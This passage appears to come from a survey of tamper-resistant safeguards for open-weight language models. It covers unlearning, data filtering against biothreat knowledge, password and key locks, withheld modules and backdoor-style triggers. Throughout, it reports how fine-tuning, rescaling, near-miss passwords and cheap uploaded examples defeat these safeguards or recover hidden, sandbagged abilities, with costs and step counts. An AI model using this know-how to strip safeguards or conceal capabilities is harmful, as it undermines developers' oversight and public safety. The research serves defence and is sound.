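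Suppose the list has only two numbers, and the layer produces (3, 1) for a passage about viruses and (1, 2) for a recipe. If c·u is (6, 8), the first part of the formula starts at (3 − 6)² + (1 − 8)² = 58 and the second part starts at zero. Training moves the virus passage's numbers toward (6, 8) and keeps the recipe's at (1, 2). The later layers learned to work with (3, 1), so when they receive (6, 8), the model produces nonsense about viruses but handles recipes as before.

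RMU never changes those later layers, because its formula depends only on numbers computed before them. The layers keep whatever they contribute to answering questions about viruses, so an attacker only has to bring the earlier numbers back to something like (3, 1). This is probably a large part of why RMU wears off so quickly.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien's team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained some on ordinary data and others on data from which a two-stage filter had removed text about biological threats.

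1. A program searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from scientific papers on hazardous biology. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the training data.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest. It rejects a document if the estimated probability of hazardous content is above a set threshold.

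The strongest version skips the classifier and removes every document that the word search flags. These made up 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a final stage that used more scientific text. In a test that included ordinary web pages, the word search caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The list includes harmless terms such as "microcephaly" and "memory b cells". Even the full two-stage filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

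The filter did little harm to the model's general ability. The unfiltered model averaged 56.1% across four general tests, and the strongly filtered one averaged 55.5%. Three versions with milder filtering scored slightly higher than the unfiltered model, so the 0.6-point difference is probably noise. However, the strongly filtered model scored 1.7 points lower than the unfiltered one on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects.

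On WMDP-bio, the strong filter reduced the score from 52.8% to 39.9%. Guessing would score 25%, but the test is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the filter reduced the score from 43% to 35%. When the filtered model had to rate each answer separately, without comparing the options, it scored 24%, which is no better than chance.

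O'Brien's team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the hazardous papers themselves, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, which the team put at more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly defeated circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text. Filtering should therefore hold up well against users who weaken a safeguard by accident.

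A filtered model can still use hazardous information that a user supplies. O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the summary came with the question. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers point out that a person who can look up the right paper could also read it without the model's help. In addition to filtering, they tried training on deliberately false biology, which often raised the model's score on hazardous questions instead of lowering it.

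Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a ten-thousand-step attack like this takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip and costs about $50. O'Brien's team think the data would be harder to get than the computing. They had a ready-made collection of 24,453 papers, and its creators had spent over $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and tests. The team concede that nobody knows how much of that effort an attacker would need.

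Maiwald and colleagues measured what the attack costs when the attacker already has the missing data. They trained models on protein sequences, leaving out all viral proteins, and then fine-tuned those models on the sequences they had left out. The largest model, with 3 billion weights, matched its unfiltered counterpart for between $47 and $79, and a model about a fifth of that size did so for around $15. The cost rises with scale, but $79 is still much less than the cost of training a comparable model from scratch.

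### How fast the knowledge comes back

Rosati and colleagues, who developed SpecDef, ran the same attack on unlearned and filtered models. They fine-tuned each model on 1,020 WMDP-bio questions, six at a time, for at most 510 steps, and tested it on 255 held-out questions. The table gives the average number of steps, over three runs, before the model scored above 60%. If it never did, the table gives its final score. ELM is another unlearning method, and TAR is the defence that simulates attacks during training.

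| Model | Score before attack | Learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no defence | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Llama with RMU | 25.9% | Not reached (55.8%) | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| Llama with ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| Llama with TAR | 29.0% | Not reached (30.7%) | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| *Deep Ignorance*, strong filter | 40.8% | – | – | Not reached (47.6%) | 126 |

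Before the attack, the models with RMU and ELM appeared to have no knowledge of the subject. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, the attack then took only ten more steps (sixty questions) with RMU and three more with ELM than on a model with no defence. TAR withstood more steps, and the filtered model withstood the most at the two learning rates where the researchers tested it. They did not test it at lower rates because even its unfiltered counterpart learns nothing at those rates.

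The filtered model's 126 steps are hard to compare with the 10,000 in *Deep Ignorance* because the two attacks have little in common. The biggest difference is probably the data. O'Brien's team trained on scientific papers and then asked questions, so the model had to pick out the relevant facts and apply them. Rosati's team trained on questions from the same test they used for scoring. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning how that test's answers tend to look, especially since the team seems to have kept questions that a model can answer by elimination. The steps also differ in size. One step in *Deep Ignorance* covers 16 passages of about 2,000 tokens each, while all 126 steps in Rosati's team's attack cover about 750 short questions.

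The starting scores also differ. On the full set of questions, the filtered model started at 41% and needed 19 more points to reach the 60% target, while the unlearned models and TAR needed 31 to 40. On the harder versions of the test that O'Brien's team used, the filtered model started at 35% or 24%. But the target was also demanding, because reaching it meant that the attacked model outscored its unfiltered counterpart, which gets only about 53% on the full test.

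The attack's success also depends on the learning rate. Rosati's team tried two rates on the filtered model. The attack did not succeed within 510 steps at the lower rate, but it succeeded in about 126 at the higher one. O'Brien's team used 2 × 10⁻⁵ throughout, which is between the two.

The two attacks suggest that a filter's durability depends heavily on the training data available to the attacker. A few hundred well-chosen questions were more effective and worked faster than a large collection of papers. However, WMDP-bio measures factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out a project, so a model that passes it may not be useful to someone building a weapon.

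Developers may be able to make filtering more durable by adding active suppression. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical fifth of the text from ordinary training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. They measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make the model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model would.

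In the largest model, with about a billion weights, filtering alone withstood attack for 100,000 tokens. Adding RMU afterwards raised this to 150,000, and suppression during training raised it to 2.09 million. Suppression's advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from a factor of three in the smallest model to about 20 in the largest. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the amount used in the model's original training. By the end of longer attacks, the suppressed model had also lost its lead on medical exam questions over a model trained with a more precise filter, which removes individual words instead of whole documents.

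### Zero information and one-step recovery

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, which Rosati and several of the same colleagues published in October 2026, proves that showing a released model contains no information about a hazardous subject does not establish that the model will take a long time to relearn it. The approach is appealing because a developer would like to prove that relearning will be slow, not just observe it under a few attacks.

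The paper uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a model's output has zero mutual information with the right answer, seeing the output doesn't help anyone guess the answer. The proof is an example of a model that meets this condition exactly and still recovers the capability in a single step.

The model has one weight, a. Its input X is −1 or +1 with equal probability, the right answer is X, and the model's output is a × X. The developer releases it with a = 0, so it outputs 0 whatever the right answer is. The attacker's loss is ½(a − 1)², and its gradient is a − 1, which is −1 at the start. With a learning rate of 1, the first step moves the weight from 0 to 0 − (−1) = 1, and the model then gives the right answer every time.

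This works because the input already contained everything the model needed, and only the connection was missing. Something similar could happen in a language model that has never read a hazardous paper but knows a lot of ordinary biology.

Suppose the model in the example instead has two weights, a and b, and outputs a × b × X. If the developer releases it with a = 0 and b = 1, it again recovers in one step. If both weights are 0, it never recovers by this kind of training, because the gradient for each weight is multiplied by the other weight, which is zero. The two releases give identical outputs and contain equally little information, so a measurement of information cannot distinguish the one that offers no protection from the one that cannot be trained this way.

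The paper also re-examines the *Deep Ignorance* models. Like SpecDef, the paper's technique rescales some of the weights so that the model's answers stay the same but training affects it differently. An attacker can do this in one pass over those weights, without extra data or training. After 293 steps of fine-tuning on WMDP-bio questions, the models' average scores over three runs were as follows.

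| Model | Questions used in the attack | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Strong filter | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong filter, rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction slowed its learning so much that it scored 42.7% on the held-back questions, below the filtered model. The researchers conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* reflects "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning the particular numbers that happen to represent the model.

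That claim is stronger than the paper's results support. The rescaled filtered model matched the unfiltered one on questions it had trained on, which a model can partly memorise. On new questions it was still six points behind, so rescaling removed a little over half of the original gap of about 15 points. Three short runs are not enough to show how much of the remaining gap would survive a better attack. The paper is more cautious in its closing discussion. It says filtering and unlearning may well slow an attack, but a guarantee would also need limits on how the attack can proceed.

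### Trying to block future learning

If the information in a model does not determine how fast it relearns, a defender might try to interfere with the learning itself. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe that forbidden text still produces gradients in a model that has stopped giving forbidden answers. They try to shrink those gradients.

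This approach relies on gates, which are common in current language models. When a gate's input is strongly negative, changing that input slightly has almost no effect on the output. The gradient for the weights that feed a gate is multiplied by the slope of the gate's response, so training barely moves those weights where the response is flat. For SiLU, the type of gate in the models that Li and colleagues tested, the slope is 0.5 at an input of 0 and about −0.0004 at an input of −10, which makes the same training signal over a thousand times weaker at −10.

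The method finds the gates that matter and pushes their inputs down.

1. The program briefly fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on examples from the forbidden subject.
2. It compares the copy with the original and selects the gates whose inputs rose most.
3. It discards the copy, returns to the original weights and trains them to reduce a combined loss.

The combined loss is

**L = L_sup + λ_s · L_seal + λ_r · L_ret**

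L_sup discourages forbidden answers and L_ret preserves normal ones, as in ordinary unlearning. L_seal squares the amount by which each selected gate's input exceeds a negative threshold, then averages the results. With a threshold of −5, for example, an input of −2 contributes 9 and an input of −6 contributes nothing. λ_s and λ_r set the weights of L_seal and L_ret.

In practice the seal is far from complete. In the model for which Li and colleagues report slopes, the selected gates' average slope fell by only about 24% on forbidden text, and by 11% on text the model was supposed to keep handling normally.

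On WMDP-bio, they attacked Zephyr-7B by training it on papers it had not seen during the defence. After 125 steps, the undefended model scored 65.4%, the sealed model 34.1% and a model with RMU 34.8%. RMU did slightly better than the sealed model on the other two biology measures. The attack was mild, with a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ and 150 steps in total, and all nine defences tested kept the score below 40%. RMU failed after about 40 steps when Rosati's team trained on questions at a similar learning rate, so this test is probably weak evidence of how well any of the nine would resist a determined attacker.

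Li and colleagues also tried to stop models from learning facts about invented authors that were not in their training data. They recorded how many of these facts an attacker could extract while keeping at least 90% of the model's general ability. Sealing reduced the attacker's best score from 50.1% to 27.9% on a Llama model with 1 billion weights. It made almost no difference on the largest model, Qwen3.5-9B (98.5% without sealing and 98.4% with it), and on a Llama model with 8 billion weights the attacker did better against the sealed version, scoring 86.2% instead of 53.7%. Even when the defender had exactly the same facts as the attacker, which a developer cannot count on, the attacker's best score on Qwen3.5-9B fell only to 96.1%. In that case sealing mainly delayed the attack, with a score of 45.1% at the halfway point, compared with 90.9% without sealing.

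Unlike SpecDef, the method allows ordinary fine-tuning. Three sealed models learned economics almost as well as undefended ones. If someone can strengthen the seal and get it to work on larger models, a hospital could adapt a sealed model to its own records.

### Nothing left to unlock

Maiwald and colleagues judge strict data filtering to be the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. Measurements mostly support that judgment among methods that leave the model trainable, although an attacker with good data can still undo the filtering for less than $100.

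However, filtering is flawed as a keyed control because it leaves the key holder nothing to unlock. When a key holder lifts a refusal, the model can answer because it already has the knowledge. A filtered model lacks that knowledge, so a vetted laboratory that wants help with virology would have to collect the data and train the model itself, just as an attacker would. If both spend the same $50 and face the same search for data, the asymmetry is 1, and the laboratory has no advantage over the attacker.

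The developer would have to give the laboratory something that outsiders lack. For models that run on a company's own servers, O'Brien's team suggest a restricted library of hazardous documents, which the model could consult only when working for trusted users. This works poorly for a downloaded model, because anyone who has the documents can supply them, and many are published papers. The developer could instead train a second, unfiltered model for trusted users, which would require another full training run.

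Maiwald and colleagues mention an option that requires fewer resources. During training, a developer can confine the hazardous knowledge to a small part of the model's weights. The developer then removes that part before release and keeps it, so the public gets a model without the knowledge.

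## Letting authorised users lift a restriction

If a developer withholds part of a model from release, that part is in effect a key, because anyone who receives it can put it back. A simpler approach is to release the whole model but train it to refuse until it receives a password. Both methods are meant to give a vetted laboratory an ability that the public doesn't get, which data filtering cannot do.

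### Who would get a key

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives an example of a question that needs such a key: "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system. A model that judges only the text can't distinguish between them, so it will either turn away the researcher or help the attacker.

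Wybitul proposes sorting sensitive knowledge into categories and asking users to prove who they are. In a sketch for biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and information about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. Existing services check identities for under $2 a user. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that demanded verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. A bigger worry is that some countries don't issue the relevant certificates, which would shut out legitimate researchers there.

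*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes a similar scheme for computer security. The model would block requests for working demonstrations of software flaws unless the user was an approved security researcher.

These schemes suit models that run on the developer's servers, where the developer can check a user's credentials before each answer. With a downloaded copy, the user has to supply the proof of authorisation, such as a password or a file.

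### Passwords in the prompt

Liu and colleagues trained models to recognise a password made of ten random tokens, which the user puts ahead of the question (Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SUDOLM*, call it the SUDO key). Their training data has two parts:

- D_pub contains ordinary questions. For each one, the data marks a helpful answer as better and a refusal as worse.
- D_priv contains restricted questions. With the key in front, the detailed answer is better and the refusal worse. Without the key, it is the other way round.

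For a restricted question x with the key λ in front, training reduces the loss

**L_priv = −log σ( β · log[f_θ(y_w | λ, x) / f_ref(y_w | λ, x)] − β · log[f_θ(y_l | λ, x) / f_ref(y_l | λ, x)] )**

Here y_w is the better answer and y_l is the worse one. f_θ is the probability the model now gives an answer, and f_ref is the probability it gave before this training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far training may move the model from its original version. The loss for public questions is the same but without λ, and training reduces the sum of the two losses.

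This example uses β = 1. Both ratios start at 1, so the difference is 0, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training then makes the detailed answer four times as likely and the refusal half as likely, the difference becomes log 4 − log 0.5 = log 8, σ gives 8/9, and the loss falls to 0.12.

The lock distinguishes very well between users with the key and users without it. When Liu and colleagues restricted medical questions, three Llama models correctly chose whether to answer or refuse 99.7% to 100% of the time. With the key, the Llama 3 version scored 92.5 for the quality of its medical answers, compared with 91.8 for a model trained on the same material without a lock. Its score on MMLU, a broad academic test, fell from 65.2% to 63.9%. In a second experiment, which restricted facts about a tenth of a set of invented authors, the models chose correctly 95% to 98% of the time. This is only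 4 to 7 points more than a model would have scored by always refusing to discuss those authors (91%).

Liu and colleagues tested whether outsiders could guess the key by trying ten random keys at each of three lengths, and the models refused every time. Random guessing is infeasible anyway, since Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ different ten-token keys. The team concludes that only an exact match works, but this test can't establish that because probably none of the thirty keys was close to the real one.

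Near misses can open a similar lock, in which a model answers only after a wake phrase. In *Identity Lock*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained models to respond to phrases such as "Hey! SylphicMind!". They put the phrase in front of 90% of the training questions and replaced the answers to the other 10% with "Sorry, I don't know." Their Qwen2-7B model then answered practically every question that included the phrase and at most 0.25% of those that didn't. GPT-4o mini did worse, answering 19% of medical questions without the phrase. Similar words also worked when the wake word was "Vivid": "Bright", "Lively" and "Vibrant" each opened the model at least 99.8% of the time. Most guesses failed when the wake word was the invented name "SylphicMind", but "EtherealMind" opened the model.

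Unlike an ordinary password check, which accepts one exact string, a model trained to lift a restriction when given a password seems to learn roughly what the password is like. A random string is therefore a much better choice than a word with synonyms.

Even an unguessable random password is shared by every copy of the model, so one leak unlocks them all. *Locket* (2025) adds that attackers can extract passwords from the weights, and that a developer would have to repeat the fine-tuning for each new client and each new restricted feature.

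Neither Liu's team nor Su's tested whether fine-tuning could remove the lock. Su's team was worried about someone stealing the credentials for a hosted model, which would not give the thief access to the weights.

### Training around the password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built password locks in order to break them. They wanted to know whether a developer who tests a model for dangerous abilities would find the ones it hides. Their training set was

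**D_lock = {(x, weak answer to x)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer to x)}**

where x stands for the questions in some task and ∪ joins the two parts into one set. In the programming task, the strong answers came from a capable coding model with 7 billion weights and the weak ones from Pythia-1B, a much poorer model. Without the password, the locked model therefore writes code like a bad programmer. Most of the training prompts in the weak part contained a wrong password, so that the model would learn to respond only to the right one.

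A model locked this way gives poor answers where a SudoLM model would refuse, but in both cases the ability is still in the weights. Greenblatt and colleagues tried to recover that ability by fine-tuning without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training on a single good example was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information.

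Unlocking one subject also tended to unlock the others, even when each subject had its own password, although the results on MMLU varied by subject. This is a concern for a developer who wants to sell access to a mild category to many users and reserve a dangerous one for a few, because an outsider with good examples of the mild material might unlock both.

Recovery did fall short in some cases:

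- In the code critique task, where the model has to explain what is wrong with a program, training on reference critiques left it well below its performance with the password.
- Examples written by a weaker model often produced weaker results, however many the researchers used.
- When they had no examples and could only reward correct answers, training sometimes failed because the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reward. This happened in mathematics with Pythia-1B as the weak model.
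- Small networks that learned the lock during their original training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as networks locked afterwards. They still unlocked.

The exception for critiques offers little protection, because recovery was nearly complete when the examples came from the strong model itself. Anyone with the password can produce answers of that quality, so a vetted user who posts a few online could help outsiders break the lock without revealing the password.

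Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to make their locks hard to remove, but they mention self-destructing models as something a determined developer might add. A designer could combine a password with TAR or SEAM, and the combined lock would last about as long as those defences do.

Later attacks have confirmed the weakness in bigger models. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) covers eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and its method recovered the hidden ability about as well as fine-tuning. On password-locked models released by other researchers, it closed 94% to 99% of the gap for two versions of Mistral-7B but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B.

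Fine-tuning is not always the best way to unlock a model. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), fine-tuning brought two locked Mistral models to between 18% and 39% accuracy, and the paper's own method of editing the weights brought both to about 52%. Prompts containing five worked examples, which take almost no effort and leave the weights unchanged, reached 58% on one model and 51% on the other.

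*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide their abilities for other reasons. This caveat matters to developers looking for models that conceal things of their own accord, but it doesn't help someone designing a keyed control, because these experiments broke deliberately installed password locks.

### Keys that act inside the model

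Some designers have moved the key from the prompt to the numbers that pass between the model's layers. In *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, Khan (2025) puts the lock just before the last layer, which turns a long list of numbers into a choice of the next token. Without the key, added code shuffles the list, flips some of the signs and reflects the result. A list such as (3, 1, 2) might reach the last layer as (−1, 2, 3), which the layer cannot use. With the key, the code applies the inverse operation and the model works normally. Khan also trained the models to print a block marker whenever the key is missing.

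In tests on two small models, perplexity was about 30 with the key and about a million without it. Three separate keys, for general questions, code and mathematics, each unlocked its own area at least 91% of the time and another area at most 10% of the time. The added code made the models about 40% slower.

However, the scrambling is done by code that runs beside the model, and anyone who downloads the model can delete that code. Khan assumes that nobody can bypass the code and that the secret it relies on stays on a protected server. Neither assumption holds once the model is publicly released. Deleting the code would probably leave only the model's trained tendency to print the block marker, which is another password lock.

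SpanKey, which Yan (2026), in *SpanKey*, introduced, makes the network itself depend on the key. The secret is a matrix B with a few rows, and a valid key is any weighted sum of those rows. Suppose the rows are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Twice the first plus three times the second is (2, 3, 5), and in every valid key the third number is the sum of the other two. A random list such as (2, 3, −4) breaks the pattern. During training, the program draws a fresh valid key each time and uses it to rescale the numbers at certain layers:

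**h′ = h × (1 + γ · tanh(k))**

Here h is one of the layer's numbers, k is the matching number in the key, tanh keeps k's effect between −1 and 1, and γ sets the strength of the lock. The network learns to work with numbers rescaled by valid keys.

A model trained only with valid keys learns to ignore the key. An image classifier that Yan trained this way scored 90.4% with a valid key and 90.1% with a wrong one. Yan therefore added a penalty for doing well without authorisation. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the penalty pushed the model to assign equal probability to every possible token when it had no key.

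| Lock strength γ | Perplexity with the key | With no key | With a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13.87 | 13.87 | 13.87 |
| 0.5 | 13.99 | 40,864 | 39,579 |
| 1.0 | 14.77 | 42,263 | 38,358 |
| 2.0 | 17.39 | 42,248 | 20,194 |

A perplexity of 14 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, so at a perplexity of 40,864 its predictions are little better than random. At a strength of 0.5, the authorised user loses almost no performance.

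Those figures apply to running the model as supplied and do not measure how hard it is to repair. Yan tested repair only on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Fine-tuning that network on 50 labelled images restored its accuracy to 97.9%, compared with 99.0% for the same network with a valid key and 64.8% for a new network trained on the same 50 images. The attacker did not need to know B or where in the network the key acted. Yan did not repeat the attack on GPT-2, so the difficulty of removing that lock is unknown, but nothing in the design suggests that it would be high.

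Yan acknowledges that SpanKey depends entirely on keeping B secret, since anyone who has B can use any weighted sum of its rows as a key. Yan also acknowledges that the lock fails if an attacker has the weights and a little labelled data. An open-weight release gives everyone the weights. Even so, Yan's is the only one of these four access-control papers that tests whether fine-tuning can remove the lock.

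### Keeping part of the model back

The other kind of key is a missing part of the model, which an attacker has to rebuild. The most developed version is GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues published in July 2026 in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*.

Each layer of a language model contains a block, called an MLP, that processes one token at a time and stores much of what the model knows. GRAM puts several small extra blocks, called modules, beside the main one, with one module for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

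**h_out = E_1(h_in) + m_2 · E_2(h_in) + … + m_N · E_N(h_in)**

E_1 is the main block, which is always on. The others are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. If the main block contributes 5 to one of the layer's outputs and the virology module contributes 2, that output is 7 with the module on and 5 with it off.

This only helps if the model's knowledge of virology is stored in the virology module. GRAM does this with gradient routing, in which the subject of the training text determines which weights the program updates. The main experiment used the following rules.

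1. On virology text, the main block and the virology module are both on. The program always updates the module but updates the rest of the model only half the time.
2. On ordinary text, the main block is on and the program updates it. One time in five it also switches on a random module and updates that too, so that the model works equally well with or without modules.
3. Modules that are off for a piece of text learn nothing from it.

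After training, the developer removes a capability by deleting its module. The half in the first rule is a compromise between never updating the shared weights on sensitive text and always updating them. In a smaller experiment, never updating them gave the cleanest separation but made the model worse at everything. Always updating them made the model better at everything, including the subjects that deleting the module was meant to remove.

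Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio. A score of 0.77 on a subject means that an ordinary model reached the same skill at predicting text 77% of the way through its training, so a score of 1 matches the fully trained ordinary model. Their simplest test used children's stories and treated four topics as "sensitive". The table compares GRAM with data filtering, which requires a separate model for each combination of topics, and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method.

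| Method | Ordinary stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

A score of 0.77 can still mean the topics were removed, because most words in a story about aliens are the same as in any other story. The filtered model is a fairer comparison because it never saw the removed topics, and it did no worse at predicting them.

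The team then trained a model with 800 million weights on web text, code and scientific papers. It had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. GRAM again came close to matching filtering, and used a fifth of the training compute that filtering needed for the five versions they compared. Several modules could be on at once without interfering with each other, so four modules allow 16 combinations. A laboratory could have access to the virology module, a security firm to the cybersecurity module, and a government agency to both.

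GRAM was also more robust to missing labels. When the researchers removed the labels from half of the training text, the filtered model scored 0.85 on subjects it was supposed to lack, because it had learned them from unlabelled documents, while GRAM scored 0.60. They attribute the difference to GRAM's modules, which, once they have begun to specialise, also absorb most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text. This may matter a great deal in practice, because training sets of trillions of tokens are never labelled perfectly.

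### How well the gap holds at larger sizes

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM performed much like the filtered models at every size, and the gap between removed and retained subjects widened as the models grew. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which carry over to any subject, while larger ones learn more specialised facts that the main block cannot supply. The evidence is weakest for the two largest sizes, which had only one training run each. At 5 billion weights, a change in the training procedure also inflated the results for the retained subject.

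To test whether the models could relearn a removed subject, the team fine-tuned each one on 512 passages about that subject, roughly 0.5 million tokens, and kept the best result. At 800 million weights, this undid most of the unlearning, but GRAM resisted about as well as filtering did. Larger models resisted better. The table gives the sizes involved, and its last three columns are calculated from the team's figures.

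| Model | Weights in one module | File size at two bytes per weight | Training text per subject | Recovery text as a share of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.6 million | 1.2 MB | 2.4 million tokens | 22% |
| 800 million | 49.2 million | 98 MB | 40 million tokens | 1.3% |
| 2 billion | 132.2 million | 264 MB | 101 million tokens | 0.5% |
| 5 billion | 351.3 million | 703 MB | 249 million tokens | 0.2% |

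The last column explains part of the improvement. The simulated attacker gets the same 0.5 million tokens at every size, while the amount to be relearned grows a hundredfold. A real attacker would use more text, and the fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used nearly 600 times as much. Roland and colleagues say their test models a limited adversary, and they expect one with more resources to recover some of the capability, as with filtered models.

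They also measured only how well the models predict text. They leave open whether the separation survives the later training that turns such a model into a chat assistant, and how to handle the overlap between virology and ordinary medicine, which is considerable.

### A module as a key

Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the sensitive modules before an open-weight release. Their design suggests that a developer could then give the deleted modules to vetted users, though they did not test this. The developer would publish the model without the virology module, and a vetted laboratory would download the public model, receive the module as a separate file and add it back in. In the 800-million-weight model, the virology module has 49.2 million weights, or about 98 MB at two bytes each, so the file would take seconds to send. Nobody without the file could guess all the missing weights, and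 the public copy contains no access check that someone could remove.

This improves on filtering alone, where the asymmetry is 1. Suppose an identity check and the file transfer together cost the developer $2, and an outsider can relearn the subject for $50. The asymmetry is then 25, or more if the data is hard to find. That is still poor, because leaving out the module keeps people from bypassing a lock but not from learning virology.

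*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) argues that withholding parameters undermines the purpose of an open release, and that distributing them securely becomes impractical as models and levels of access multiply. The second objection has some force, because a module with the same 7% share of a 500-billion-weight model would be a 70 GB file. The paper instead proposes hiding the private abilities inside the released weights and revealing them with a key smaller than the set of weights LoRA adds. But then everyone who downloads the model also gets the hidden abilities, and someone might unlock them without the key by training the model further.

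A withheld module also stays secret only as long as every recipient protects it. *Beyond the Binary* recommends verified-access programmes for the riskiest models, like those of dbGaP and the UK Biobank, which release genetic and medical data only to approved researchers who meet security standards. Such rules make leaks less likely, but a leaked module is as hard to recall as any other download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that whoever holds the weights can pass them on without the developer's knowledge.

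A leaked module also does wider damage than a leaked login, because every public copy of the model has the same main block and the leaked file works with all of them. The developer can train the next model with a new module that is incompatible with the old file, but anyone who has both the old model and the leaked module can keep using them together.

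## Building a trigger that only a key holder can fire

A withheld module can give a vetted laboratory an extra ability, but it can't stop a copy that is already running. To make a shutdown possible, the designer has to add a behaviour before release that stays dormant until a particular input, called a trigger, switches it on. Password locks use the same technique, but their trigger lifts a refusal instead of causing a shutdown.

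A designer can train a model to stop or refuse when it receives a trigger, using the same method as a backdoor attack. In such an attack, the attacker slips examples into the model's training data that pair a trigger with some harmful behaviour. The model then passes ordinary tests because the testers never type the trigger.

### Teaching a model to respond

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, tested several protective uses of triggers. They train a model on ordinary questions with ordinary answers, and on questions that contain the trigger, paired with the answers the designer wants in that case. Training reduces

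**L = L_clean + λ · L_trig**

L_clean measures how badly the model does on the ordinary examples, L_trig measures how badly it does on the triggered ones, and λ sets how much the triggered ones count.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows why this ties the behaviour to the trigger. Let t be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't, and let the probability of refusing be σ(a + b × t), where σ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Both weights start at 0, so the model refuses half the time with or without the trigger. The ordinary examples push a down, while the triggered examples push both a and b up. With equal numbers of each, the pushes on a cancel in the first step and only b changes. After many steps, a might be about −5 and b about 10. The model then refuses 0.7% of the time without the trigger and 99.3% of the time with it.

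Real models learn triggers quickly. Li and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 13 billion weights, each on 200 ordinary and 200 triggered examples. The trigger was a fixed marker in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. All four models refused every harmful request in the test when the marker was present, and showed the triggered behaviour at most 2% of the time when it was absent. Ten to twenty triggered examples were enough for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen models, and training the Llama model took about two and a half minutes.

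Other triggers were less reliable. One meant to unlock privileged medical answers worked only 82% of the time on Gemma-2-9B, and less often when the model had to learn three other triggers as well. At 82%, a shutdown order would fail on about one copy in five, which is too often for it to be much use.

The researchers report that the training barely affected the models' other abilities, but some of their tests could hardly have detected any damage. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, every trained model scored 50%, the same as guessing.

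### A secret prompt that protects refusals

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, used a trigger to preserve a hosted model's refusals when customers fine-tune it. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model by uploading examples. These examples can remove the refusals even though the customer never receives the weights. Wang and colleagues cite an attack on a GPT model that needed ten harmful examples and cost less than $0.20.

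The company could mix some refusals into the customer's data, but it would need a lot of them. Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment gets by with very few:

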